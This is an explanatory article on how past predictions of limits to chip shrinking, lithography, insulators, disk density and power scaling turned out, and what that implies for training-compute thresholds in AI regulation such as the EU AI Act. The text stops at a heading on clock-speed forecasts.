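# How often predicted limits on computer hardware have held, and what that means for compute thresholds in AI law

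## What are hardware limits and compute thresholds?

A hardware limit is a point at which some property of computer chips, such as their speed or the size of their parts, stops improving. Engineers and physicists have been predicting such limits since the 1960s. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in a law. If training an AI model takes more operations than that, the law's duties apply to the model. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. Hardware limits matter for compute thresholds because the number in the law stays fixed while chips and training methods change, and how much chips change depends on whether they reach a limit.

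### Transistors, Moore's law and Dennard scaling

A transistor is an electrical switch. The type that fills modern chips is the MOSFET, in which current flows through a short channel of silicon between two contacts. A third contact, the gate, sits above the channel on a very thin insulating layer, and enough voltage on the gate turns the switch on. Engineers wire these switches into circuits that add, multiply and store numbers. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a single piece of silicon that carries the switches and their wiring. Manufacturers use light to print the patterns for these parts on the silicon, a process called optical lithography. The first silicon chip, which Fairchild announced in 1961, had four transistors. By 2015, manufacturers could economically fit more than 10 billion on one, according to Chris Mack's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* in IEEE Spectrum.

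Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Adding components to a chip lowers the cost of each one, until defects become so common that the rejected chips push the cost back up. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put the number of components that minimized this cost at 50 per chip, noted that it had roughly doubled every year, and extrapolated it to 65,000 by 1975. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, which is the version people now mean. In The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, Moore attributes the popular "18 months" figure to an Intel colleague, Dave House, who was talking about computer performance. Moore's law is about how many components it is economical to put on a chip, and it doesn't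 imply that the chip will be faster.

The speed came from Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power, so a chip can run faster without running hotter. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) described the method, which divides every dimension of the transistor and its voltages by a factor κ and multiplies the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ. The current then falls by a factor of κ and the circuit switches κ times faster. Because power is voltage times current, each circuit uses 1/κ² as much power. It also occupies 1/κ² of the area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same. Dennard and colleagues built and measured devices with κ = 5, which lets 25 times as many circuits fit in the same space, each five times as fast. They also reported that the voltage swing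 needed to turn a transistor properly off does not shrink in proportion. Leakage through transistors that were supposed to be off later helped to end the rule, in the mid-2000s.

### Physical, engineering and economic limits

Moore's 1975 talk shows that "limit" can mean several things. Moore divided the roughly 65,000-fold growth in chip complexity since 1959 into its causes. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines about 32, for a combined factor of about 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of roughly 100 to what he called circuit and device cleverness, mostly the removal of wasted space. Each cause had its own limit. Line widths were still far from any bound set by the charge on the electron or the atomic structure of matter. Chips could keep growing as long as reducing defects was worth the money. Cleverness was nearly used up because the newest memory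 layouts had hardly any wasted space left, and Moore expected at most another factor of four from it.

A physical limit follows from the laws of nature and holds for any machine, including those not yet invented. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* derives several from the speed of light, the quantum scale and the strength of gravity, without forecasting technology. Another is Landauer's limit, the least energy a machine must dissipate when it erases one bit of information. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, puts it at 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, a very small fraction of what real chips dissipate. Physical limits are hard to dispute, but they are often too far from current hardware to help a manufacturer predict the next decade.

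An engineering limit follows from the methods that engineers know at the time, though people who predict one often start from a real law of physics. For example, light cannot be focused to an arbitrarily small spot. Markov explains that for the 193-nanometre lasers chipmakers use, the textbook diffraction formula gives a smallest feature of the wavelength divided by 2.8, or about 69 nanometres, which should have made it impossible to print 65-nanometre transistors. Yet manufacturers went on to use the same lasers for the 45- to 22-nanometre generations. They lit the mask (the stencil for the pattern) at an angle and distorted its shapes so that the blurred image came out right. The formula still holds, but the prediction also relied on an unstated assumption that the mask must look like the pattern it prints.

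An economic limit is the point at which the next improvement costs more than it is worth. According to Mack's article, in the decade before 2015 the cost of each square centimetre of finished silicon rose about 10% a year, while the area of a transistor shrank about 25% a year. The cost per transistor therefore still fell by roughly 17% a year (1.10 × 0.75 ≈ 0.83). If silicon had become a third more expensive each year, the cost per transistor would have stopped falling, even though transistors could still physically be made smaller with existing techniques. The same concern applies on a larger scale to factories. The Chip Letter quotes a rule, sometimes known as Moore's second law, that the cost of a chip plant doubles every four years.

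Physical, engineering and economic limits overlap in practice, since physical limits tend to appear first as higher costs. The distinction still matters because a new method can overcome an engineering limit and a bigger market can postpone an economic one, but neither can change a physical limit.

### Three outcomes: held, passed, bypassed

A prediction can be scored only if the forecaster named a quantity and the value at which it would stop. For example, a forecaster might have predicted that processors would never run at more than 5 billion cycles per second. The limit held if processors stalled near that speed and computers stopped getting more useful. It was passed if processors reached 10 billion. It was bypassed if processors stalled at about 5 billion but manufacturers got more work out of each chip in another way, such as putting many processors side by side. In that case the forecaster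 was right about speed, but anyone who took the forecast to mean the end of progress was wrong. By this test the diffraction limit above was passed, because features became smaller than the formula seemed to allow.

Whether a predicted limit was passed or bypassed matters a lot for judging forecasters, but it hardly matters for a law that counts operations, because in both cases the number of operations a dollar buys keeps rising.

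### How to count training operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s is a measure of speed, in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip much used for AI, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that rate, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Training compute is the total number of FLOP performed by all the chips over the whole of the training, and compute thresholds refer to this total.

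For language models there is a shortcut which needs only two numbers. A model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its training text comes in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Then

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). The six is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data, sets out the count for a single layer of a network. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards from the error, using two more operations per parameter to find how the error depends on the layer's inputs and another two to find how it depends on the parameters.

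Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

One A100 running at its full rate would need about 640 years for this. Ten thousand would need a little over three weeks at their full rate, or nearly seven weeks at half that rate, which is closer to what they average in practice.

The shortcut gives somewhat low estimates, partly because it leaves out the work that grows with the length of text a model reads at once. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) includes fuller counts for three of Meta's Llama 2 models, which are 12%, 13% and 20% above the shortcut's estimates, with the largest gap for the largest model. Adding 20% to the example gives 7.6 × 10^24. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so errors of this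 size are tolerable unless a model is very close to the threshold.

Developers can also calculate compute from hardware use by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak rate and the fraction of that rate they achieved. The Commission gives the example of an image generator that took 200,000 hours of A100 time. At a peak rate of 300 trillion FLOP/s and 50% use, that is about 10^23 FLOP. Because the two methods start from different facts, a regulator can check one against the other.

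People disagree more about what belongs in the total. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1% to it. That argument was weaker a year later, when *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the EU's Joint Research Centre, cited an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model in the later stages of training.

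### What a compute threshold is for

Legislators care about the harm a model could do, but they write counts of arithmetic steps into law mostly because developers can estimate them before training. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, but a developer has to plan a large training run and reserve the chips for it in advance. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know one to three weeks before the main run begins whether a model will exceed a threshold.

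A high threshold also spares small developers, because operations cost money. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing alone costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, not counting salaries and earlier experiments. They assume a rental price per chip that they call optimistic. A university group or young company without that much money stays below the threshold and doesn't have to prove anything. Using less compute to avoid the rule is also unattractive, because the same methods would then produce a weaker model.

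The weakness of compute thresholds is that compute is only indirectly related to harm. More compute goes with better predictions on test data, which go with more capabilities, which go with more risk, but each link is loose. Heim and Koessler therefore want thresholds to serve only as a first filter, used to pick out models for closer examination. Tests of those models would then determine which safeguards they need. That seems to me the right role for a compute threshold, and it means some errors are tolerable.

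Those errors are over-inclusion, where a threshold covers models it was not meant to cover, and under-inclusion, where it misses models it was meant to cover. Both are hard to identify until the legislator has said which models the threshold is meant for. Erben and colleagues contrast the aim of finding the most advanced models of the moment (they suggest the top 10 to 20) with the aim of finding every model that reaches a fixed level of capability. Covering a five-year-old design that anyone can now reproduce is over-inclusion under the first aim but may be correct under the second.

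### How chips and algorithms move a fixed line

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how money becomes AI performance in two steps. First, an investment i buys a compute budget b = f_h(i), the number of operations available. Its size depends on hardware price-performance, which is the operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. The efficiency of the algorithms then determines the performance p = f_a(b) that this budget yields. Improvement in either step has an access effect, which makes a given level of performance cheaper, and a performance effect, which lets a given investment buy a better model.

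A compute threshold fixes an amount of training compute, so cheaper hardware and better algorithms affect it differently. Cheaper hardware changes who can afford to cross the threshold. Suppose that 10^25 operations cost $7 million. If price-performance doubles, the same run costs $3.5 million and more developers can cross the threshold, but a model trained with that many operations is no better than before. Algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, changes what developers can build below the threshold. If a new method halves the operations needed for some capability, a model that used to take 1.6 × 10^25 operations takes 8 × 10^24, and the law no longer covers it even though it is just as capable.

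If a hardware limit stopped price-performance from improving, the cost of reaching a compute threshold would stop falling, and new developers could cross it only by finding more money. Models below the threshold would still improve for as long as algorithms did.

Chip and algorithm improvements are separate with one exception, the use of shorter, less precise numbers. Some of the gain in price-performance has come from chips that calculate with such numbers, which Pilz and colleagues credit with up to a tenfold improvement. These chips are useful for training only if the training method tolerates the rounding. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer who switches to shorter numbers can therefore perform many more operations for the same money, and come closer to the threshold, without getting a proportionally better model.

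## Did the predicted limits on shrinking components hold?

Most of the predicted limits did not hold. For decades, smaller components were the main reason a dollar bought more operations each year, so engineers repeatedly tried to predict how small components could get. Their predictions usually started from sound physics but used wrong numbers elsewhere in the calculation, such as how good a lens could be or how much leakage designers would tolerate.

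### Optical lithography

A lithography machine projects the pattern on a mask through a lens onto silicon coated with a light-sensitive chemical, the resist. Three numbers determine the narrowest line it can print:

smallest line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The process factor k covers nearly everything else, including the chemistry of the resist and how tightly the factory controls its process. To print finer lines, a chipmaker needs a shorter wavelength, a larger aperture or a smaller k.

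Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructed how experts in 1977 used this formula to predict the end of optical lithography. They believed that apertures could not go much above 0.167, that k was about 1, and that light with a wavelength below about 240 nanometres would be impractical. Dividing 240 by 0.167 gives a limit of about 1,440 nanometres, or 1.44 micrometres (µm). The experts expected machines using X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths, to take over before the end of the 1980s. (Henderson calls the 240-nanometre light the "i-line", a name that belongs to a mercury lamp's line at 365 nanometres, but the 1.44 µm forecast depends on 240.)

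The aperture of 0.167 seemed to have two independent reasons behind it. The machines that dominated the market from 1974 to 1980 focused light with mirrors, and it was very hard to give those mirrors a larger aperture. The other reason was depth of focus, the distance above and below the silicon surface within which the image stays sharp. It equals 0.5 × wavelength ÷ aperture², so it shrinks faster than the line width as the aperture grows. Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the width of the smallest line. With k at 1, that means

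0.5 × wavelength ÷ aperture² = 3 × wavelength ÷ aperture.

The wavelength cancels and the aperture comes out at 0.5 ÷ 3, which is 0.167 again.

Both reasons stopped holding within a few years. Machines with glass lenses, which could be improved further, appeared in 1978, and Nikon and Canon entered the business in the early 1980s and made a series of advances in lens design. Chipmakers also learned to work with a depth of focus roughly equal to the line width, which replaces the 3 in the equation with a 1 and raises the permissible aperture to 0.5. Better resists and process control brought k down to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. By 1994 the experts had revised the limit to about 0.2 µm, which optical lithography would reach in three or four years at the industry's rate of progress.

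Henderson argues that years of small improvements to one design had led people to mistake current performance for an absolute limit. Such a belief can also be self-fulfilling, because people who hold it invest in the alternatives. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. If X-rays had taken over on schedule, the formula would have seemed a good explanation afterwards.

X-ray and electron-beam lithography did not replace optical lithography, partly because optical lithography kept improving. The first X-ray machines were designed to print lines 1 to 1.5 µm wide, but by 1994 a replacement had to reach about 0.1 µm. X-ray masks were also harder to make, because they had to be the same size as the finished pattern, while optical masks were typically five times larger. Resolution was never the main obstacle for electron beams. According to Pease, researchers used them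 to draw lines under 0.1 µm wide in 1960 and a 0.01 µm feature in 1963. Pease concludes that a new technology must be ten times better than an established one to displace it.

In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Moore was warier about predicting roadblocks but still could not see how conventional optics would get beyond 0.18 µm. He admitted that he and others had said the same about 1 µm. His reason this time was that finer lines seemed to need a wavelength that almost all materials absorb. Byte's *limits of computing* (1997) put the limit for ultraviolet lasers and optical tricks at about 0.1 µm.

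Chipmakers went past all of these figures by improving each term of the formula. They shortened the wavelength from 436 nanometres in the late 1970s to 365, 248 and finally 193. *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (Semiconductor Digest, 2003) still listed a further step to 157 nanometres as a possible innovation, but that step never reached production because immersion, which puts water between the lens and the silicon, made it unnecessary. The numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 in air but can reach about 1.35 in water, because water bends light more strongly. *A 45nm Logic Technology with High-k + Metal Gate Transistors*, by Mistry, Allen and colleagues, reports that Intel printed its 45-nanometre generation with 193-nanometre light without needing immersion.

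The process factor also fell. Besides the angled light and distorted masks described earlier, engineers used masks that shift the phase of the light so that waves from neighbouring openings cancel in the gap between them. According to Semiconductor Digest, these methods combined halved the smallest printable line. Its article *So many options, so little time* reports that in 2000, engineers from ST Microelectronics and Canon printed 130-nanometre patterns with 248-nanometre light by exposing the same layer twice.

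The table puts these steps into the formula. In every row but the first, the process factor follows from the other three numbers.

| Case | Wavelength (nm) | Aperture | k | Smallest line (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 1977 | 240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1,440 |
| Double exposure, 2000 | 248 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 130 |
| Immersion, one exposure | 193 | 1.35 | 0.27 | 38 |
| Extreme ultraviolet | 13.5 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 13 |
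| Extreme ultraviolet, larger aperture | 13.5 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 8 |

One limit is physical. For a pattern of equal lines and gaps, k cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure, because a finer pattern spreads the light too widely for the lens to capture enough of it to form an image. For immersion machines, that limit is about 36 nanometres, and they stopped just short of it. Chipmakers then got around the limit with multiple patterning. They print every second line, then print the missing lines in the gaps, so neither exposure contains a pattern too fine for the lens. This requires more masks, more steps and very precise alignment.

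Extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, eliminated many of those extra steps. Moore was right about absorption: air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors. This delayed their arrival. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) quotes an engineer who had heard in 2002 that extreme ultraviolet was the next big thing and was still waiting twelve years later. Chipmakers began using it in production around 2019. ASML, the machines' only manufacturer, reported in *The ongoing evolution of Moore's Law* (2022) that it was in high-volume use for the 5-nanometre generation and that a version with an aperture of 0.55 was in development.

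Researchers originally called extreme ultraviolet lithography "soft X-ray lithography", so one could argue that the experts of 1977 predicted the right successor but were wrong about the date by some thirty years. Their figure of 1.44 µm was wrong either way, because ordinary ultraviolet machines were already printing lines about 38 times narrower before extreme ultraviolet arrived. Those lines were also nearly five times narrower than Moore's 0.18 µm.

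### The smallest possible transistor

People also predicted limits on how small a transistor could be and still work. Wallmark and Marcus (1961), in *Maximum packing density and minimum size of semiconductor devices*, concluded that for the devices themselves "the end of the road to smaller size has already been reached." They considered a computer with 100,000 components that should run for a month between failures. A very small device contains so few impurity atoms that random variation makes some devices faulty, and cosmic rays can upset or damage it. In the fuller version, *Minimum Size and Maximum Packing Density of Nonredundant Semiconductor Devices* (1962), they put the smallest practical device at a cube about 10 µm on a side.

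Neighbouring transistor gates on current chips are roughly 50 nanometres apart, about 200 times less than the predicted limit. The mechanisms behind the prediction were real, though. Moore recounts that memory chips in the 1970s lost bits at random when alpha particles from their own packaging struck the silicon. The limit in the 1962 title was for "nonredundant" devices, and Wallmark and Marcus recommended redundancy as a way round it. Memory designers later added spare bits that let a computer detect and correct such errors.

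Hoeneisen and Mead (1972) made a more detailed calculation in *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*. A depletion region, a zone with almost no mobile charge, surrounds each end of a transistor's channel. If the channel is so short that the two zones meet, current flows even when the gate is off. Adding impurities to the silicon makes the zones thinner, but then the gate needs a stronger electric field to turn the transistor on, and too strong a field destroys the insulator beneath the gate. So the strength of the insulator sets the minimum length of the channel.

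For a circuit running at 2 volts, they calculated a minimum channel length of about 0.4 µm, a tenth of the shortest at the time, and a maximum density of around 30 million transistors per square centimetre. They wrote that chips would reach the limit within a decade at the rate of growth at the time. They also calculated a floor of about 0.02 µm, below which the depletion regions would meet even with no voltage applied. Mead recalled in a 2015 *Q&A* that the result was about two orders of magnitude smaller than anyone had thought possible. The 0.4 µm estimate was still too cautious, as Intel engineers were measuring transistors with 0.12 µm channels at 1.8 volts by 1998.

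Several of the assumptions behind the 0.4 µm limit had changed by then. The limit was for the more demanding of two transistors in a circuit that applied twice the supply voltage to one gate. The other transistor could be as short as 0.24 µm, and the circuits that later became standard don't need the doubled voltage. Hoeneisen and Mead also allowed a field of 3 million volts per centimetre in the insulator, which they called an arbitrary choice. Intel's transistors had 1.8 volts across 4.5 nanometres of insulator, a field of 4 million volts per centimetre. Engineers had also learned to put the impurities where they were most useful instead of spreading them evenly. Hoeneisen and Mead had warned that their limits applied only to transistors "as we know them today".

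Later estimates also moved down. The National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* cites a 1995 analysis by the engineer James Meindl that put the minimum channel length of an ordinary transistor at about 100 nanometres. Brinkman and Pinto, in *The Future of Solid-State Electronics*, expected shrinking to continue for 10 to 15 years, to about 50 nanometres. Meindl later discussed channels of about 10 nanometres in SpaceNews, but for transistors with gates on two sides of the channel. A gate that surrounds more of the channel controls it better, so the channel can be made shorter before it leaks current.

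The 0.02 µm (20-nanometre) floor has been much more accurate than the 0.4 µm limit. Gates on the most advanced chips are about 15 nanometres long and have shrunk very little in recent years. The close match is partly luck, since these transistors have a very different structure from the flat ones of 1972.

### The gate insulator

There is also a limit to how thin the insulator under the gate can be, because electrons can tunnel through a very thin barrier, and the leakage rises steeply as the barrier gets thinner. For over thirty years the insulator was silicon dioxide, and chipmakers made it thinner with each generation so that the gate kept control of a shorter channel. Thompson, Packan and Bohr found in *MOS Scaling* that for two decades Intel's channels had stayed about 45 times as long as the insulator was thick.

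In 1998, Thompson and colleagues set the limit at the thickness where this leakage equals the small current that already flows through a transistor when it is off. For a gate 0.1 µm long at 1 volt, that thickness is about 1.6 nanometres. From this they derived a minimum gate length of 0.10 µm, which they expected production to reach in 2002. They also listed possible replacement insulators, but nearly all had a serious problem, because they needed a metal gate and the obvious metals made short transistors harder to switch off.

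The prediction about the insulator was close. *The High-k Solution*, by Intel engineers (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007), reports that the silicon dioxide insulator had thinned to 1.2 nanometres, about five atoms thick, in the generation that entered production in 2003. It got no thinner in the next generation, by which time leakage had grown about a hundredfold.

Transistors kept shrinking because engineers found an insulator that could be thicker without weakening the gate's control of the channel. That control depends on k ÷ thickness, where k is the insulator's dielectric constant (unrelated to the k of lithography). Silicon dioxide has a k of about 4, so a material with a k of 20 can be five times as thick and give the gate the same control, while far fewer electrons tunnel through it. Bohr and colleagues chose a compound of hafnium. For two years every candidate had trapped stray charge,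 until they deposited the material one layer of atoms at a time. The new transistors were then slow and hard to turn on. The team fixed this by replacing the silicon gate with metal, using a different metal for each of the two kinds of transistor on a chip.

Production began in 2007, with features as small as 35 nanometres. Zeitzoff, Murto and Huff report in *Future IC fabrication rests on solutions to circuit and device scaling issues* that the industry, in its 2001 roadmap, had expected to use such insulators from 2005. Silicon dioxide reached its limit roughly where Thompson and colleagues had predicted, but manufacturers bypassed that limit with another material and made gates shorter than the predicted minimum based on it.

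Hoeneisen and Mead had also considered tunnelling, and concluded in 1972 that the oxide could not be thinner than 5 nanometres. The physics was the same in both papers. The figure fell from 5 to 1.6 and eventually to 1.2 nanometres mostly because designers became willing to accept more leakage.

### Moore's 1975 forecast of slower doubling

Moore's 1975 forecast was about how fast the number of components per chip would grow, rather than how small components could get. Moore thought circuit designers had nearly run out of wasted space to remove, so the number would double every two years instead of every year, starting around 1980. The 1995 paper explains that Moore didn't put the change sooner because Intel was about to announce a new type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, with a larger one to follow, and these would have kept the old pace going for a while. Then the alpha-particle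 problem appeared. Charge-coupled devices were especially sensitive to it, and Intel never sold them as memories. The slowdown came at once, as Moore's calculation had implied it should.

People still disagree about how accurate the two-year figure was. It was extremely accurate according to an article from the Electrochemical Society, but too pessimistic according to Semiconductor Digest, because larger chips and finer lines together gave about 60% more transistors a year through the 1980s and early 1990s, a doubling every 18 months. On either figure, growth slowed for the reason Moore gave. His forecast, the best in this section, came from separating the causes of past growth and asking which one was running out.

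Even so, engineers later found more clever designs. ASML's examples include upright, fin-shaped transistors and flash memory that stacks its storage cells in layers, with as many as 176 layers by 2022.

### Colwell's forecast and the meaning of "3 nm"

In 2013, Robert Colwell, a former Intel chip designer then working at the US defence research agency DARPA, predicted when Moore's law would end. Merritt (2013) reports in *Moore's Law Dead by 2022, Expert Says* that Colwell chose 2020 as the earliest year, would accept 2022, and expected the end to come at the 7- or 5-nanometre generation. Merritt defined the law as fitting twice as many transistors on the same area of silicon every two years.

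Colwell was wrong if judged by the names of chip generations, but those names no longer measure a length. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began volume production of 5-nanometre chips in 2020, 3-nanometre chips in late 2022 and 2-nanometre chips in late 2025. Generation names once corresponded roughly to the half-pitch, half the distance from one line to the next in the densest pattern. Then gates became shorter than the name. Thompson and colleagues, for example, expected gates of 0.10 µm in a 0.13 µm generation. More recently, the numbers in the names have shrunk faster than the parts. Each new number is about 0.7 times the previous one, whether or not lengths shrink that much, because multiplying every length by 0.7 would halve the area. In the industry's 2021 roadmap, a 3-nanometre process has gates 48 nanometres apart and metal lines repeating every 24 nanometres, whereas a 3-nanometre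 half-pitch would mean lines repeating every 6 nanometres.

Colwell's prediction holds up better when judged by actual density. TSMC says its main 3-nanometre process has about 1.6 times the logic density of its 5-nanometre process, and its 2-nanometre process has about 1.15 times the overall density of the 3-nanometre one. Together these make an increase of about 1.8 times over five years, which overstates the gain for a typical chip because memory cells shrank less than logic. Doubling every two years would have given an increase of 5.7 times. So the pace Merritt described ended at about the time Colwell said it would, though components kept shrinking.

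Manufacturers partly got around the slowdown by putting more silicon in each processor. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has 54 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. Its B200, released in 2024, has 208 billion on two pieces in one package. Buyers therefore still got close to twice as many transistors per processor every two years, but only because each processor contained more silicon.

Forecasts about transistor design from the same period were also a little pessimistic. At a 2014 panel covered by Semiconductor Engineering, Rob Aitken of the chip designer ARM thought fin-shaped transistors might reach their limit at 7 nanometres and gates that surround the channel might arrive at 5. TSMC kept the fins through its 3-nanometre generation and changed design only at 2 nanometres.

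### Density and cost per transistor now

The analysis firm TechInsights estimated in 2025 that TSMC's 2-nanometre process fits about 313 million transistors into a square millimetre of its densest logic. That is about a thousand times the maximum density that Hoeneisen and Mead gave.

It is now more doubtful that costs will keep falling than that components will keep shrinking. Moore noted in 1995 that the price of a transistor had fallen about ten-million-fold since 1960, equivalent to halving every 18 months. By then he worried more about money than physics, and he expected finances to control the pace of progress. A typical piece of factory equipment had cost about $12,000 in 1968, and a production tool would soon cost $12 million. An extreme ultraviolet machine now costs well over $100 million.

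For a long time, larger wafers (the discs of silicon from which chips are cut), faster machines and fewer defects offset the increases. Predictions that these improvements would no longer be enough have failed before. A chart from around 2004 projected that the yield, or share of chips that work, would fall with each generation. Semiconductor Engineering reports that ten years later the 28-nanometre generation had good yields, because defects per layer had fallen and manufacturers had added fewer layers than projected.

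The latest step, from 3-nanometre to 2-nanometre chips, looks worse. TSMC does not publish prices, but press reports put a 3-nanometre wafer at about $20,000 and a 2-nanometre wafer at about $30,000. If the newer wafer holds 15% more transistors, each transistor costs about 30% more (1.5 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.3). The increase in manufacturing cost may be smaller, because prices include a profit margin that strong demand for AI chips can push up. Still, buyers can no longer count on smaller transistors to make each operation cheaper, so more of the gain has to come from lower power use and better chip design.

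### Magnetic disks

Hard disks are a useful comparison because their predicted limit came from different physics. A disk stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains. To fit more bits into the same area, engineers must make the grains smaller, but the energy that holds a grain's magnetic direction in place is proportional to the grain's volume. Below a certain size, ordinary heat flips grains at random and the data fade. Grains of a magnetically harder material would resist the heat, but the recording head cannot produce a field strong enough to write on them.

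Charap, Lu and He (1997), in *Thermal Stability of Recorded Information at High Densities*, calculated from this that conventional recording, in which the magnetization lies flat along the disk, would stop at about 36 gigabits per square inch. Manufacturers passed that figure within a few years, and took flat recording to about 100 gigabits by coupling two magnetic layers together, which made the bits more stable. From 2005 they turned the magnetization upright, which allowed stronger writing fields and therefore magnetically harder materials. Some newer drives also heat each spot with a laser while writing to it, which makes the material magnetically soft until it cools. Densities are now well over 1,000 gigabits per square inch.

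Disk designers still have to trade stability against ease of writing. The mistake, as with the 1977 prediction about lenses, was to treat the other quantities in the calculation as fixed.

### The predictions and their outcomes

| Prediction | Made in | Outcome | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest device about 10 µm across (Wallmark and Marcus) | 1962 | Passed | Gates now about 200 times closer together |
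| Smallest channel about 0.4 µm at 2 volts (Hoeneisen and Mead) | 1972 | Passed | 0.12 µm at 1.8 volts by 1998 |
| Absolute floor of about 0.02 µm for the channel (Hoeneisen and Mead) | 1972 | Roughly held so far | Gates now about 0.015 µm |
| Doubling slows from one year to two around 1980 (Moore) | 1975 | Held | Slowed about five years early, to 18–24 months |
| Optical lithography stops at 1.44 µm in the 1980s (experts cited by Henderson) | 1977 | Passed | 38 times finer in one exposure |
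| Optical lithography stops at 0.2 µm by about 1998 (experts cited by Henderson) | 1994 | Passed | 5 times finer; successor about 20 years late |
| Conventional optics stop at 0.18 µm (Moore) | 1995 | Passed | Nearly 5 times finer |
| Flat magnetic recording stops at 36 gigabits per square inch (Charap and colleagues) | 1997 | Passed | About 3 times; over 25 times with later methods |
| Silicon dioxide insulator stops at 1.6 nm (Thompson and colleagues) | 1998 | Bypassed | Stopped at 1.2 nm; hafnium replaced it |
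| Gate length stops at 0.10 µm in 2002 (Thompson and colleagues) | 1998 | Passed | 6 to 7 times shorter |
| Density stops doubling every two years by 2020–2022 (Colwell) | 2013 | Bypassed | About 1.8 times in five years; transistors per package kept doubling |

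## Did the predicted limits on speed and power hold?

Some predicted limits held, but forecasters erred in both directions. Processor clocks stopped getting faster in the mid-2000s, well short of the speeds the industry expected, because faster chips would have run too hot. Chips still did more arithmetic each year because manufacturers fit more of it into each clock cycle. Several forecasts about power were too pessimistic.

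### Why Dennard scaling ended

Most of a processor's power used to go into charging and discharging its wires and gates. That power is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency.

Dennard scaling kept the heat per square millimetre constant only because the voltage fell by the same factor κ as the dimensions. If the voltage stays the same, the lower capacitance and the higher frequency cancel out, so each circuit uses as much power as before and the heat per square millimetre rises by κ². Since κ is about 1.4 per chip generation, the heat per square millimetre then doubles with each generation.

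Leakage stopped the supply voltage from falling. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, and it switches quickly only if the supply voltage is well above that threshold, so lowering the supply means lowering the threshold too. But a transistor is never completely off, because a few electrons always have enough thermal energy to get across, and their number grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Steve Furber, a chip designer, told Byte in 1997 that leakage grows tenfold for every 60 millivolts the threshold drops. At that rate, lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 volts raises leakage about 2,000-fold. Making the transistor smaller doesn't change the 60 millivolts, which is the thermal voltage kT/q (Boltzmann's constant times temperature, divided by the electron's charge), about 26 millivolts at room temperature, multiplied by ln 10.

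Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that processors ran at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. The supply voltage then fell in step with feature size until the 130-nanometre generation, when it was about 1.3 volts, and hardly fell after that. By then designers had to balance leakage against switching power. Total power was lowest when leakage was around 30% of switching power, and lowering the threshold voltage further would have added more leakage power than it saved in switching power.

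The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) identifies the thickness of the gate insulator as a second limit that chips reached around this time. The hafnium insulators of 2007 overcame this limit but could not change the thermal voltage.

Designers had also used up their safety margin. Horowitz and colleagues found that power density had risen 30-fold even as voltage fell, mainly because clock frequencies doubled each generation, much faster than transistors sped up. Engineers raised frequencies this quickly partly by splitting each instruction into more, shorter steps. Air cooling becomes difficult at around 100 watts per square centimetre, according to *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013), a report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government.

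The industry had escaped a similar problem in the 1980s, when the power used by a chip rose from about one watt to more than ten. Manufacturers switched to CMOS, a different type of circuit that used roughly a tenth of the power. No comparable replacement was ready in 2004.

The physical minimum for supply voltage is below one volt. Markov puts the lowest workable supply at around 0.2 volts, which simple circuits have reached, and notes that circuits running near or below their threshold voltage can use 100 times less energy. These circuits are much slower, so the limit applied to chips that had to be both fast and cool. Designers could still use many slow circuits instead.

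### Forecasts of clock speed

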